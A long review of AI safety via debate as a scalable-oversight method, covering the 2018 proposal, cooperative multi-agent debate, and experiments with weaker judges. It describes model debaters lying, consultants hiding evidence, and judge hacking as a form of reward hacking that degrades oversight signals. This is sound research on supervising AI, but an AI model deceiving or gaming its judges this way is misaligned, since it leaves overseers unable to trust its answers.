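# Experiments restoring weak judges and adversarial incentives to language model debate

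## What debate was designed to guarantee and what later systems left out

Debate is a proposed method for training AI systems on questions whose answers their supervisors cannot check unaided. Two AI debaters argue over a question, a judge weaker than either of them picks a winner, and training reinforces whatever the winner did. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Since 2023, "debate" has also referred to systems in which several copies of a language model compare answers and settle on one, to get more questions right. Models exchange arguments in both kinds of system, but the systems differ in who decides, what a participant gains by winning, and whether the argument is used to train the model.

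The 2018 proposal addresses the limits of human feedback. A person can train a model by demonstrating a task or, if they can't do the task themselves, by rating the model's attempts. Rating stops working when the flaws in an answer are too subtle for the rater to see. Another model could point them out, but its criticisms may also be flawed and need a critic. Scalable oversight is the general problem of giving accurate training signals to systems more capable than the people supervising them. Debate turns the chain of criticism into a contest between models, and a person judges only the end of it.

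### The 2018 game

The simplest version has five steps.

1. Both agents see a question.
2. Each agent states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which agent gave the most true and useful information.
5. One agent's win is the other's loss (the game is zero-sum), and each agent maximises its own chance of winning.

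Irving and colleagues use a running example in which two debaters answer a question about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, which the judge had not considered. Bob counters that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The exchange stops when one side no longer expects another statement to change the judge's mind. Alice loses because Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska, and she may not switch her answer to Hawaii.

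That last rule keeps debates short. The full case for a destination is a tree of points and counterpoints too large to show anyone, and a debate follows a single path through it. If both debaters are strong and want to win, each steers towards the other's weakest point, so the outcome of that one path is evidence about the whole tree.

Training uses self-play, in which a model improves by playing against itself, as DeepMind's Go program AlphaZero did. Using the same weights for Alice and Bob also keeps them equally strong, which the game needs because a much stronger Alice could lie in ways that Bob cannot refute. After training, the system can stop after step 2 and answer without the argument. Wells and colleagues (2026) remark in *Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy* that many people in AI safety know the idea of getting AIs to debate but have not realized that the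 original proposal concerns training.

The case for debate rests on the claim by Irving and colleagues that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat this as an empirical matter that may hold in some settings and fail in others. If it holds, they hope that both agents would tell the truth as convincingly as they can at a Nash equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing strategy alone. They also hope that ordinary training methods would find something close to that equilibrium, and that the resulting agents would be about as capable as agents trained with no safety measures, so that developers would have no reason to avoid the method.

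Two features of the design matter for what came later. First, each debater picks its own answer, so neither has to defend a falsehood to be rewarded. Second, the debaters' rewards must oppose each other, so that each gains by exposing the other and has no motive to collude. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both agents whenever both seem honest, since training a powerful system to be convincing sounds dangerous. They thought this would make matters worse, because nobody has a definition of honesty to put into the reward, so the agents could collude on consistent lies.

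### The complexity analogy

The formal argument for debate uses complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. It models the human judge as a polynomial-time algorithm H, meaning that H's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. It then compares the questions H can settle alone with those it can settle with debaters.

The judge H can solve the problems in P on its own. If one agent, Alice, can give it a piece of evidence x to check, it can also solve the problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to verify. If a second agent, Bob, can then answer with y, Alice wins if she can find an x such that H accepts whatever y Bob produces, written ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y). This reaches one level higher in the polynomial hierarchy, and each extra turn adds another level. When the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question,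 the game reaches PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues proved that for any problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge with whom optimal play gives the right answer.

Counting primes shows how a judge this weak can still settle a hard question. Suppose Alice and Bob are debating how many primes there are below about a billion, and the judge can test one number for primality but not a billion. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half of the range, and the judge subtracts to get the count for the upper half. If her total is false, at least one of the half-counts is also false, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and after about thirty rounds they disagree over a single number, which the judge tests. The judge only has to add, subtract and test one number,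 and Alice's only safe strategy is to give the true total at the start.

This guarantee assumes that the debaters play optimally with unlimited computing power and that the judge applies H without error. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and do not expect practical systems to reach all of PSPACE. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) later worked on the first assumption in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, looking for protocols in which the honest debater wins with limited computation. The best-known threat to the guarantee is obfuscated arguments, which are false arguments whose flaw neither debater can find with a feasible amount of computation.

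The theory implies that above some threshold of judging ability, debate is limited mainly by the debaters, but nobody knew in 2018 whether people were above it. Training could also go wrong if both agents learned to be honest, forgot how to expose lies for lack of practice, and then lost to a copy that went back to lying. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the blog post that announced the paper, acknowledged that no theory guarantees that self-play will reach optimal play or correct statements. Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, listed two questions among those still needing empirical evidence: whether lying stays harder than telling the truth when statements are not easy to fact-check, and whether people can judge accurately when the debaters are better than they are at persuasion and deception.

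### The cooperative form

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, May 2023) described a procedure that many later systems follow. Several copies of one language model answer a question independently. Each copy then receives the others' answers and a prompt to use them as additional advice and give an updated response. The cycle repeats, usually with three copies and two rounds, and the copies nearly always converge on one answer.

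One of their examples is a school word problem about the total number of gems in a chest. The chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One agent makes an algebra mistake and answers 225. The other calculates 140 rubies and 280 emeralds, and answers 595. After reading the other's solution, the first agent corrects its ruby count but gets the emeralds wrong and answers 560. In the next round it changes its answer to 595, and both agents agree.

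Du and colleagues tested this on GPT-3.5, a model since superseded. On six-number arithmetic problems, a single agent was right 67% of the time, a majority vote among several agents 69%, and the debating group about 82%. The gains on grade-school mathematics were smaller (77%, 81% and 85% respectively). The advantage over voting is less certain than these figures suggest. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2023 test by Huang and colleagues in which debate on reasoning tasks did no better than majority voting over an equal number of model responses.

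The procedure does not reward agents for finding fault. Du and colleagues found their agents rather "agreeable", which they attributed to the models' earlier training on instructions and human feedback. Prompts that made the agents more stubborn produced longer debates and better final answers. Agents sometimes converged on a wrong answer and then confidently affirmed it. This is tolerable in a system built to raise average accuracy, but it is the failure that a system meant to catch a model's errors most needs to avoid.

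This form spread quickly. In *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026) reviewed 141 studies of multi-agent debate: 14 from 2023, 57 from 2024 and 70 from 2025, when their search ended in July. They found no accepted definition of the term. Most designs let every agent read every other agent's full text and then take a vote, a pattern the field adopted by convention without systematic comparison. Some systems include a judge, such as an early design in which agents argue tit for tat while the judge manages the exchange and extracts a solution. But a judge who is as able as the debaters, and whose verdict rewards none of them, is closer to a chairman than to the overseer Irving and colleagues had in mind.

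### Five elements side by side

Du and colleagues named the 2018 proposal as the work most similar to theirs. They noted that humans assess the debates in that proposal, but the two also differ in other ways.

| Element | Adversarial debate (Irving and colleagues) | Cooperative multi-agent debate (Du and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker judge | A person, or a model standing in for one, decides who won | No judge; the answer the agents converge on stands |
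| Opposed rewards | One debater's win is the other's loss | No rewards; a prompt asks each agent to take the others' answers into account |
| Choice of side | Each debater picks its own answer and must then defend it | Each agent picks its own answer and may drop it in any round |
| Training of weights | Self-play changes the model; the debate can stop at deployment | None; the debate runs again for every question |
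| Whose accuracy counts | The judge's during training, so that the debater's own answer improves | The group's final answer |

Cooperative debate keeps only the choice of side, in a looser form. It also needs no access to a model's weights, so anyone who can send prompts to a commercial model can build a cooperative debate system, which partly explains its popularity.

Researchers who restored the weak judge also left out parts of the original design. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) describes an agenda from Anthropic and New York University in which each debater argues for an assigned answer to a two-choice question, and the judge weighs the whole transcript instead of one disputed point. The plan was to train the judge on questions whose answers the experimenters already knew and hope that the skill would carry over to questions whose answers they didn't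 know. Irving and colleagues had kept the judge fixed in their own experiment because they argued that training the judge and debaters together presupposes the knowledge of the truth that debate is supposed to do without. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, also assigned sides, and noted that their debate was inspired by the 2018 paper but implemented differently.

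Assigning sides guarantees that the debaters disagree and that exactly one of them is right. Wells and colleagues found that when two equally able models choose their own positions, they often reach essentially the same solution and then argue over minor details. Their remedy, which several groups share, is to give the debaters different roles. A proposer offers an answer, a critic evaluates or attacks it, and the judge rules on that one answer. The critic's role varies between papers. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) lets the critic agree with the proposer if it thinks the answer is correct. In the training game in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), the proposer receives the fraction r of judge votes in its favour and the critic receives 1 − r, so the critic gains from rejection whether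 or not the answer is right.

### Making a judge weaker, and what to compare against

Experimenters can make a judge weaker than the debaters in two ways. They can create an information gap by hiding something from the judge, typically the text that a question is about, even if the judge is otherwise as able as the debaters. Or they can create a capability gap by choosing a less able judge and showing everyone the same material.

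The information gap goes back to the 2018 paper, which described it as replacing "thinks better" with "knows more". Irving and colleagues had no language models good enough to debate, so they used images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small image classifier that named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time when it saw six random pixels. When an honest player and a liar each committed to a digit and took turns revealing six pixels to the judge, the honest player won 88.9% of the time. This first experiment already departed from the design, because the experimenters decided in advance who would lie and the players chose their pixels by search instead of by training. The players also could not fake pixels, although most statements in an argument can be faked.

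Accuracy under debate means little without a comparison. The simplest is the direct-answer baseline, in which the judge answers alone. When there is an information gap, the accuracy of a judge who can read the hidden text also provides a natural ceiling. Khan and colleagues call these two judges the naive judge and the expert judge.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced the other standard comparison, consultancy. A single expert argues unopposed for one answer, and the judge may ask questions. The expert has a 50% chance of having to defend the wrong answer. Michael and colleagues meant this as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common method of training a model on people's ratings of its outputs. If raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, that method teaches a model to sound right.

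Assigned consultancy is probably too easy a baseline to beat, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledged in 2024, because no sensible developer would make a model argue for the wrong answer half the time. They therefore added open consultancy, in which the consultant argues for the answer it would have chosen itself. Beating only assigned consultancy is fairly weak evidence that a protocol works.

### Two accuracies

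Judge accuracy is how often the judge's verdict is correct, and proposer accuracy is how often the proposer's own answer is correct, regardless of the verdict. Experiments that prompt models to defend assigned answers can measure only judge accuracy, because the debaters don't give answers of their own. Training experiments are mainly meant to improve proposer accuracy. In a 2026 post on the Google DeepMind training work, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that at deployment they keep only the proposer's first response. They compare the critic to a highly motivated defence attorney. The critic may even lie, and the protocol still works as intended as long as the proposer's first answer is correct.

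A little algebra shows how the two can part. Let p be proposer accuracy, a the chance that the judge accepts a correct answer, and b the chance that it accepts a wrong one. Then:

- the proposer's average reward is pa + (1 − p)b, which equals b + p(a − b);
- judge accuracy is pa + (1 − p)(1 − b).

The proposer gains by being right more often whenever a is larger than b, almost regardless of the size of either number. In a hypothetical example, p = 0.8, a = 0.9 and b = 0.3 give a judge accuracy of 86%. Suppose the critic then learns to persuade the judge to reject most answers, so that a falls to 0.3 and b to 0.1. The judge still accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones, so the proposer still has reason to improve. But even if p rises to 0.9, judge accuracy falls to 36%.

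Judge accuracy can just as easily rise while proposer accuracy stays the same. For example, a prompted critic that spots errors might cut b from 0.3 to 0.1 and leave a at 0.9, which raises judge accuracy from 86% to 90%. Proposer accuracy stays at 80% because no weights have changed.

In one respect, the algebra overstates how well training works, because b is an average over all wrong answers, whereas training searches for the ones the judge accepts most readily. If the judge prefers some of these to correct answers, the reward lowers the proposer's accuracy. Winning through the judge's errors instead of by being right is called judge hacking, a form of reward hacking, and both proposers and critics can do it. Raw judge accuracy is a poor way to detect it, since a judge who accepts everything scores 90% when 90% of answers are correct. Kenton and colleagues (2026) therefore track the correlation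 between the judge's verdicts and the truth, and count a decline in that correlation during training as reward hacking.

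## Experiments in which the judge cannot see the source text

Between 2022 and 2024, several groups tested debate using short stories that the judge could not see. The first results were null and the later ones were positive, but the experimental designs had also changed, which affects how far the positive results generalise.

### The reading test and the quotation check

The questions come from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a reading-comprehension dataset. Paid writers read whole articles of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), most of them old science fiction stories, and wrote multiple-choice questions about them. Other people then answered each question under two conditions. In one, they had 45 seconds to skim the text or search it for a phrase. In the other, they had unlimited time and also named the most tempting wrong answer. For 3,360 of the 6,737 questions,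 most of the readers with 45 seconds answered wrong. On this hard subset, a majority vote of three readers with unlimited time is right 89.1% of the time.

Debate experiments keep only the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, so a guess is right half the time. Because the stories are fiction, a judge who hasn't read them has almost no other basis for choosing. The stories are also much too long to quote in full, so the debaters have to choose what to show.

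A debater could invent passages from the story, so the experimenters check quotations. Khan and colleagues used a simple program that searched the story for an exact match to each quotation, ignoring punctuation and capitalization, and labeled the quotation verified or unverified. They told the judge to trust only verified quotations. The program checks that the words appear in the story, but not that the debater has used them fairly.

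Under early versions of the instructions, model judges believed unverified quotations as readily as verified ones. Khan and colleagues rewrote the instructions and tested them by switching labels in finished transcripts. Accuracy then fell when they marked the correct debater's quotations as unverified and was high when they did the same to the incorrect debater's, as it should be if judges heed the labels.

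### Two null results

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested debates with only one turn in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*. Fourteen professional writers read the stories and argued for assigned answers in up to 500 characters, supported by one to three excerpts. They earned a bonus each time a judge chose their answer, and a larger one if that answer was wrong. The judges were 194 crowdworkers who had 90 seconds per question, during which they could look at the story. Depending on the condition, they had the story alone, the story and the writers' excerpts, or the story, excerpts and arguments.

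For about half of the questions, the wrong answer had fooled hurried readers and careful readers had judged it the best distractor. On these questions, judges were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone and 73.3% with the excerpts. Adding arguments to the excerpts did not help, as judges were then right 71.7% of the time. In a follow-up survey, nearly a quarter of the workers said they had come to mistrust the arguments and ignored them.

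One possible reason was that the two writers never answered each other, so Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. Their judges were the better-performing half of 32 people tested in a pilot. They had up to five minutes per judgement, could consult the story, and could abstain. With a mild incentive to abstain, judges who read the arguments picked the right answer 72.8% of the time after the first round and 72.2% after the counter-arguments. Those who saw only the story and excerpts scored 74.8% both times. None of these differences was statistically significant. Poor writing probably doesn't explain the result, since the researchers rated the arguments above 7 out of 10 on average.

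### Human debaters helped the judge, and GPT-4 debaters did not

Michael and colleagues changed the setup so that the judge saw only the parts of the story that the debaters quoted, could question the debaters, and decided when the debate ended. Nineteen people took part as debaters and judges, including twelve undergraduates from New York University's debate team.

Each debate began with the judge estimating the probability of each answer, nearly always at close to 50%. The two debaters then wrote opening statements without seeing each other's, after which everyone took turns. Debaters could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation. The judge's score was log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p is the final probability the judge gave the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. This rule rewards judges for reporting what they believe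 and for stopping when another round would tell them little. Consultants had double the length limits, so that a round of consultation could contain as much text as a round of debate.

The team collected 413 sessions. The judge was right in 84% of human debates and 74% of human consultancies (p = 0.04). The team estimated that flaws in the questions limited achievable accuracy to about 92.5%. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0 for consultancies.

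When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, accuracy did not detectably differ between debate (78%) and consultancy (80%). GPT-4 was a weak debater that often repeated itself, with 35% of the material it quoted in debates repeating earlier quotations, compared with 3% for people. It was also poor at deceiving judges, who were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer and only 74% when it argued for the right one. Human consultants arguing for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. GPT-4's limitations made debate less accurate and made consultancy look safer than it would be with a more skilful model.

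Under the scoring rule, a judge who declared 50% at the start and stopped would score −1. Judges averaged −0.89 in human debates and between −1.16 and −1.24 in the other three conditions, so only human debates gave judges enough information to outweigh the penalty for extra rounds.

The human result is encouraging, but it is only just statistically significant (p = 0.0487) after adjusting for differences between judges. The team also introduced consultancy in June 2023, four months after data collection began, when participants already had plenty of practice at judging human debates. Some of the ten-point gap may reflect that practice.

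### Model debaters with model and human judges

Khan and colleagues obtained a positive result using models as debaters, which Michael and colleagues had not. Their debaters were two copies of GPT-4-Turbo, a model since superseded, each assigned an answer. Debates lasted three rounds, and in each round both debaters wrote at the same time, having seen only the earlier rounds. Transcripts were limited to 900 words, or 150 words per argument in a debate and 300 in a consultancy. For every argument, the system generated sixteen drafts and kept the one rated most convincing by another copy of the model, which, like the judge, could not see the story. Selecting more strongly for persuasiveness in this way raised judge accuracy in debate and lowered it in consultancy.

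The main judge model was also GPT-4-Turbo, so it was as capable as the debaters and lacked only the story. Model judges tend to favour an answer because of its position, so each one judged every debate twice, with the order of the answers swapped the second time.

| Study | Experts | Judges | Debate | Consultancy | Judge unaided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | 84% | 74% | Not measured (chance is 50%) |
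| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | 78% | 80% | Not measured (chance is 50%) |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-4-Turbo | 76% | 54% | 48% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | People | 88% | 78% | 60% |

GPT-4-Turbo scored 92.5% when it could read the story. On a larger set of 400 questions, debate closed about 60% of the gap between a judge with no access to the text and one with full access.

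Khan and colleagues recruited 30 fluent English speakers with strong reasoning skills as human judges and paid them $35 an hour. The recruits spent a week practising on easier questions whose answers they could check afterwards, then a week on hard questions with no feedback. The team kept 21 of them, dropping those who agreed least with the others or wrote poor explanations. It did not select on accuracy, because a method meant for questions without known answers shouldn't need those answers to choose its judges. Ranking the judges by accuracy afterwards gave much the same order. The results therefore come from motivated, well-trained judges, and casual users might do worse.

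In the test phase these judges made 953 judgements on 47 questions and got 161 wrong. They were wrong in 12% of debates and 22% of consultancies. The 60% baseline accuracy for unaided people is less directly comparable because it comes from a separate set of 24 questions, which was needed because people would remember a story they had already judged.

Half of the protocols let the human judge comment or ask questions between rounds. This did not change accuracy in debate, and model judges were slightly less accurate when the transcript included a judge's questions. Khan and colleagues found this surprising, since a judge who can ask questions can steer the debate towards whatever is still unclear.

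Human judges were better calibrated in debates than in consultancies, meaning their stated confidence was closer to how often they were right. They tended to be underconfident. In the non-interactive debates, keeping only verdicts given with at least 75% confidence leaves 65% of the questions, with 94% accuracy on them. Pooling several people's verdicts on the same question, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy in debate from 88% to 95–98%. GPT-4-Turbo was overconfident by comparison. It sometimes reversed its verdict when the answers changed places, with more than 98% confidence both times.

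Model debaters helped here but had not in 2023. Julian Michael, the first author of the earlier study, told Quanta Magazine that the team had made the models "good enough at debating that you could start to see some results". That is probably part of the reason, but the pilot experiments of Khan and colleagues suggest that better prompts, a different format or the choice of judges may have mattered as much. The first pilot used GPT-4 with a 32,000-token window, the same kind of model that Michael and colleagues had used, and did not select among drafts. Debate still beat consultancy, and human judges were right in at least 86% of the non-interactive debates. In *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate*, a replication on a small computing budget, Fleming also reported that debate could be effective without models optimised for persuasion.

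### An easy baseline

In assigned consultancy, a judge who always believes the consultant scores exactly 50%, and GPT-4-Turbo scored only 54%. Most of debate's 22-point advantage for model judges therefore reflects how easily a single persuasive consultant misled GPT-4-Turbo. Human judges were more sceptical, and debate's advantage for them was ten points in both studies.

In *Open consultancy* (2024), the safety researcher Fabien Roger questioned the baseline. He argued that letting the model choose its side can work even if the model might be scheming against its supervisors, as long as training makes its answers and justifications as convincing as possible. GPT-4-Turbo picks the right answer 92.5% of the time when it has the story. If it honestly argued for its own choice and the judge always agreed, the judge would also score 92.5%, which is higher than either debate result in the table.

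That calculation assumes the consultant is honest, but a supervisor can't assume that. Roger's version makes the weaker assumption that the judge finds the best case for the truth more convincing than the best case for a falsehood. Akbir Khan replied that this may hold in debate but has no basis in consultancy. He said he could write plausible arguments both that the square root of 3 is rational and that it is irrational, and a non-expert who heard only one of them would accept it. In a debate, the judge hears both arguments and has to choose by comparing them.

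Michael and colleagues had defended assigned sides on different grounds, arguing that they model a worst case and also start both protocols at even odds, so that a judge could not score well just by trusting the expert. Assigned consultancy is therefore a reasonable control for testing whether an opponent helps a judge who faces an unreliable expert. But comparing debate with assigned consultancy doesn't show that debate is the best use of that expert, and neither Michael and colleagues nor Khan and colleagues compared debate with open consultancy in these experiments.

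### How much of the gain is retrieval?

A more serious objection is that the judge in these experiments may be able to answer the question and lack only the relevant page of the hidden story. Two debaters who each supply a few helpful passages would then raise accuracy even if the judge learned nothing from their reasoning. On this view, the experiments test how well two opposing debaters find relevant passages.

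Michael and colleagues suggested that they may have succeeded where Parrish and colleagues had failed because their debates were longer, the judge could ask questions, or the judge could not skim the story. Later findings count against the first two reasons. Questions from the judge added nothing in the experiments of Khan and colleagues, and their model judges were most accurate after only one or two rounds. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) also reports equal accuracy for one-turn and two-turn debates. These findings come from different debaters and judges, so they don't settle the matter, but they make the hidden story the most likely reason. Debate seems to be of little help to a judge who can look at the text for 90 seconds.

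Khan and colleagues also compared debates in which the debaters could only argue, only quote the text, or do both, as in the standard version. Model judges did worst with arguments alone, because a debater with the wrong answer could lie more easily. They did best with quotations alone, because adding arguments let the incorrect debater explain the evidence away. Parrish and colleagues had found a weaker version of this pattern in 2022, when excerpts helped people and arguments did not.

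Human judges behaved similarly, with 81% of respondents to a survey during the pilots saying they relied mostly on quotations. The most common cause of judges' errors, present in 67% of them, was that the correct debater had chosen poor quotations. Khan and colleagues list this dependence on quotations as a limitation. They write that without verified evidence, the incorrect debater could invent a different story in which its answer was true, and the judge would have no way to find out.

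Still, the volume of evidence can't be the whole explanation. In the sessions run by Michael and colleagues, human consultants quoted 402 characters of new material per round, while pairs of human debaters quoted 362. By the end, consultants had shown the judge 5.8% of the story, compared with 3.5% in debates, yet judges were right less often in consultancies. In 52% of the failed consultancies, the judge failed to get the decisive passage out of a consultant who was hiding it. Khan and colleagues found the same failure in 74% of their wrong consultancy verdicts. An opponent helps because it has a reason to quote the passage that the other side leaves out.

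So a large part of what debate does in these experiments seems to be retrieval, but the debaters retrieve quotations as opponents, and this improves the retrieval. Neither team reported a control that would help separate the two effects, in which the judge reads the same number of quoted words, chosen by a neutral search tool. If that judge matched the 76% and 88% accuracy of judges in the debates, the adversarial part would be adding little.

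Michael and colleagues argue that hiding the text is a fair model of supervising future systems, because those systems will know far more than their supervisors. In their view, a judge who settled most questions after seeing 3.5% of a story might do the same with a body of knowledge too large to read. They also concede that a hidden text represents only a limited kind of expertise, since some knowledge cannot be quoted from a source. A skilled translator learns what sounds right from thousands of examples, and a debater with such knowledge may be unable to show a judge where it came from. Khan and colleagues raise the same concern about what a model has absorbed in training. They expect practical debates to need evidence that can be checked in the relevant field, such as experimental data in physics.

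The debaters' honesty also limits both studies. Training had encouraged the models to answer truthfully, and they often conceded when told to defend a falsehood. A concession reveals the right answer to the judge, so it inflates accuracy without showing that the judge can catch a determined liar. Khan and colleagues chose QuALITY partly because its long stories contain enough ambiguous passages to make a wrong answer defensible, which kept concessions rare. Human debaters lie more willingly, but Michael and colleagues acknowledge that theirs may have missed the best dishonest strategies.

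Khan and colleagues had also tried debate with nothing hidden from the judge, and it mostly failed. When GPT-4 judged debates between copies of itself, it was less accurate than a single model answering directly on nine of ten standard benchmarks. The exception was TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Claude 2, a weaker judge, gained nothing from hearing two GPT-4 debaters argue over general-knowledge questions. Khan and colleagues explained that a judge with the same information as the debaters can rely on its own knowledge and ignore the debate, and that the weaker models of the time were poor at weighing arguments. They recommended trying again with the next generation of models. Later in 2024, Kenton and colleagues ran tasks with and without a hidden article.

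## Experiments in which a weaker model judges with the same information

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind thought that hiding a story from the judge weakened it in too narrow a way. Future systems will probably also reason better than their supervisors, so the team wanted tasks on which the judge was less capable, not just less informed. They built nine tasks from existing question sets, took 128 questions from each, and kept only the right answer and one wrong answer for each question.

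Three of the nine tasks hid a text from the judge: QuALITY, BoolQ (questions about Wikipedia articles) and a version of GPQA (very hard science questions) in which only the debaters could read an expert's explanation of the answer. Five tasks hid nothing from the judge: GPQA without the explanation, MMLU (school and college subjects), TruthfulQA, PrOntoQA (artificial logic puzzles) and GSM8K (school mathematics, with short programs as the competing answers). In the ninth, MMMU, everyone saw the same college-level questions and images.

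### Results by judge

Two copies of Gemini Pro 1.5 defended assigned answers for three rounds. The four judges, all old models now, were, from weakest to strongest, Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 (about equal), and Gemini Pro 1.5 itself.

Judges were more accurate in debate than in assigned consultancy on all three kinds of task. Debate compared less favorably with having the judge answer the question directly, and that result varied by judge.

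| Judge | Debate against answering alone, article hidden | Debate against answering alone, text tasks with nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse |

The hidden-article results, from different models and texts, agree with those of Khan and colleagues. But every judge did even better when it could read the article.

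On tasks where the judge had the same information as the debaters, Kenton and colleagues give little weight to results from the weakest and strongest judges. Gemma 7B was probably too weak to learn much from any transcript, and Gemini Pro 1.5 was as able as the debaters. Of the other two judges, one showed no clear gain and one showed a small gain, but its p-value of 0.037 is weak evidence in a study that made this many comparisons. On the image questions, where Gemini Pro 1.5 was the only judge, debate and direct answering did not differ significantly (p = 0.11).

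Kenton and colleagues suspected that the judges' training was partly to blame. Developers tune models to answer questions and choose tuning methods by how well the tuned models score on question-answering tests. The models have probably had less training in judging debates. If so, training them to judge might produce a gain, but the team did not try this.

They also read 24 debates that Gemini Pro 1.5 had misjudged. In 11 of the 12 logic puzzles, the judge had made a logical error of its own, often even though the losing debater had correctly identified the flaw in the winner's argument. The 12 TruthfulQA failures were more varied, and half came from ambiguous questions.

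Changes to the format made little difference. Judges were about as accurate after one round as after three, which Kenton and colleagues called a mildly negative sign for debate, although trained debaters might learn to use the later rounds for rebuttal. It also didn't matter whether the debaters wrote simultaneously or in turn. Showing the judge up to six worked examples did not help significantly. Asking it to reason step by step before its verdict either had no significant effect or lowered accuracy. Kenton and colleagues guessed that a weak judge that reasons for itself gives less attention to the debaters' reasoning, which may be better than its own. Stronger debaters raised judge accuracy only slightly, and mainly when the article was hidden.

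### Letting the debater choose its answer

Debates with assigned sides can be hard to run when the judge has the same information as the debaters. In a project at New York University, people with no programming experience judged debates about what a piece of code would output. The team dropped this design after two pilots, mainly because models such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus did not argue competently for wrong answers to easy questions, according to *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem*.

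Kenton and colleagues also studied open debate and open consultancy, in which the model chooses which answer to defend. They asked the debater model each question directly, treated its reply as the answer it would have chosen, and reused the sessions in which a debater or consultant had been assigned that answer. In open debate, they call the debater defending the chosen answer the protagonist, and its opponent defends the other answer. The model's choice was right for 88% of the questions with hidden articles, 84% of the text questions with nothing hidden, and 71% of the image questions.

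In open consultancy, the judge was about equally convinced whether the consultant had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. In open debate, the judge rejected the protagonist's wrong choices much more often than it rejected the consultant's, and right choices slightly more often.

Overall judge accuracy barely reflects this improvement, because the model usually chooses the correct answer, so a judge who trusts it is usually right. With hidden articles, judges were more accurate in open consultancy than in open debate. On the other tasks, the strongest judge was about equally accurate in both, and the weaker judges were less accurate in debate.

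An example with invented numbers shows why the improvement still matters for training. Suppose the model chooses correctly 84% of the time. A judge who believes the consultant 90% of the time, whether it is right or wrong, gives the correct verdict 77% of the time. A judge who accepts 80% of right choices and 50% of wrong ones after a debate gives the correct verdict 75% of the time. The first judge is slightly more accurate but rewards right and wrong answers equally often, so the model has no incentive to be right. With the second judge, a right answer is 30 percentage points more likely to earn the reward than a wrong one.

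This finding also bears on Roger's argument for open consultancy, which assumes that a judge finds the best case for the truth more convincing than the best case for a falsehood. These judges did not seem to find the truth more convincing when they heard only one side. The test is imperfect, because nobody had trained the consultants to be as convincing as possible. The questions where the model chooses the wrong answer are also harder than average, so its errors are harder to catch. But the judges caught more of these errors in open debate, where they faced the same difficulty.

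### Two checks on school mathematics

Panickssery, Sudhir and Kaunismaa (2024) ran a similar comparison on GSM8K in *Inference-Only Debate Experiments Using Math Problems*. They generated 100 wrong answers with worked solutions and had seven models argue in one-round debates before four judges: Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. Debate beat consultancy only slightly and did not consistently beat the judge answering alone, much as Kenton and colleagues had found.

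They also found some evidence that judges favour related models. As a judge, GPT-3.5 Turbo sided most often with GPT-3.5 Turbo debaters, and Llama 2 7B sided most often with the larger Llama 2 13B. Results may therefore depend on whether the judge and debaters come from the same model family.

In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Sudhir and colleagues (2025) created a capability gap in another way, by giving a calculator to the debaters but not the judge. Debate gave models a significantly stronger incentive to argue for the truth than consultancy did. It also beat a protocol in which the judge hears a single argument for one side, which the researchers used as a simple model of reinforcement learning from human feedback. Neither alternative includes an opposing argument, so this result doesn't show that debate beats a judge working alone.

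### A critic who is free to agree

By 2026, much stronger models were available as judges, and Elasky and colleagues used them in the proposer-and-critic format. The critic may agree with the proposer's solution, and after two rounds of speeches the judge decides whether that solution is correct. The main comparison is with open consultancy, so neither format forces a model to defend an answer it assesses as wrong.

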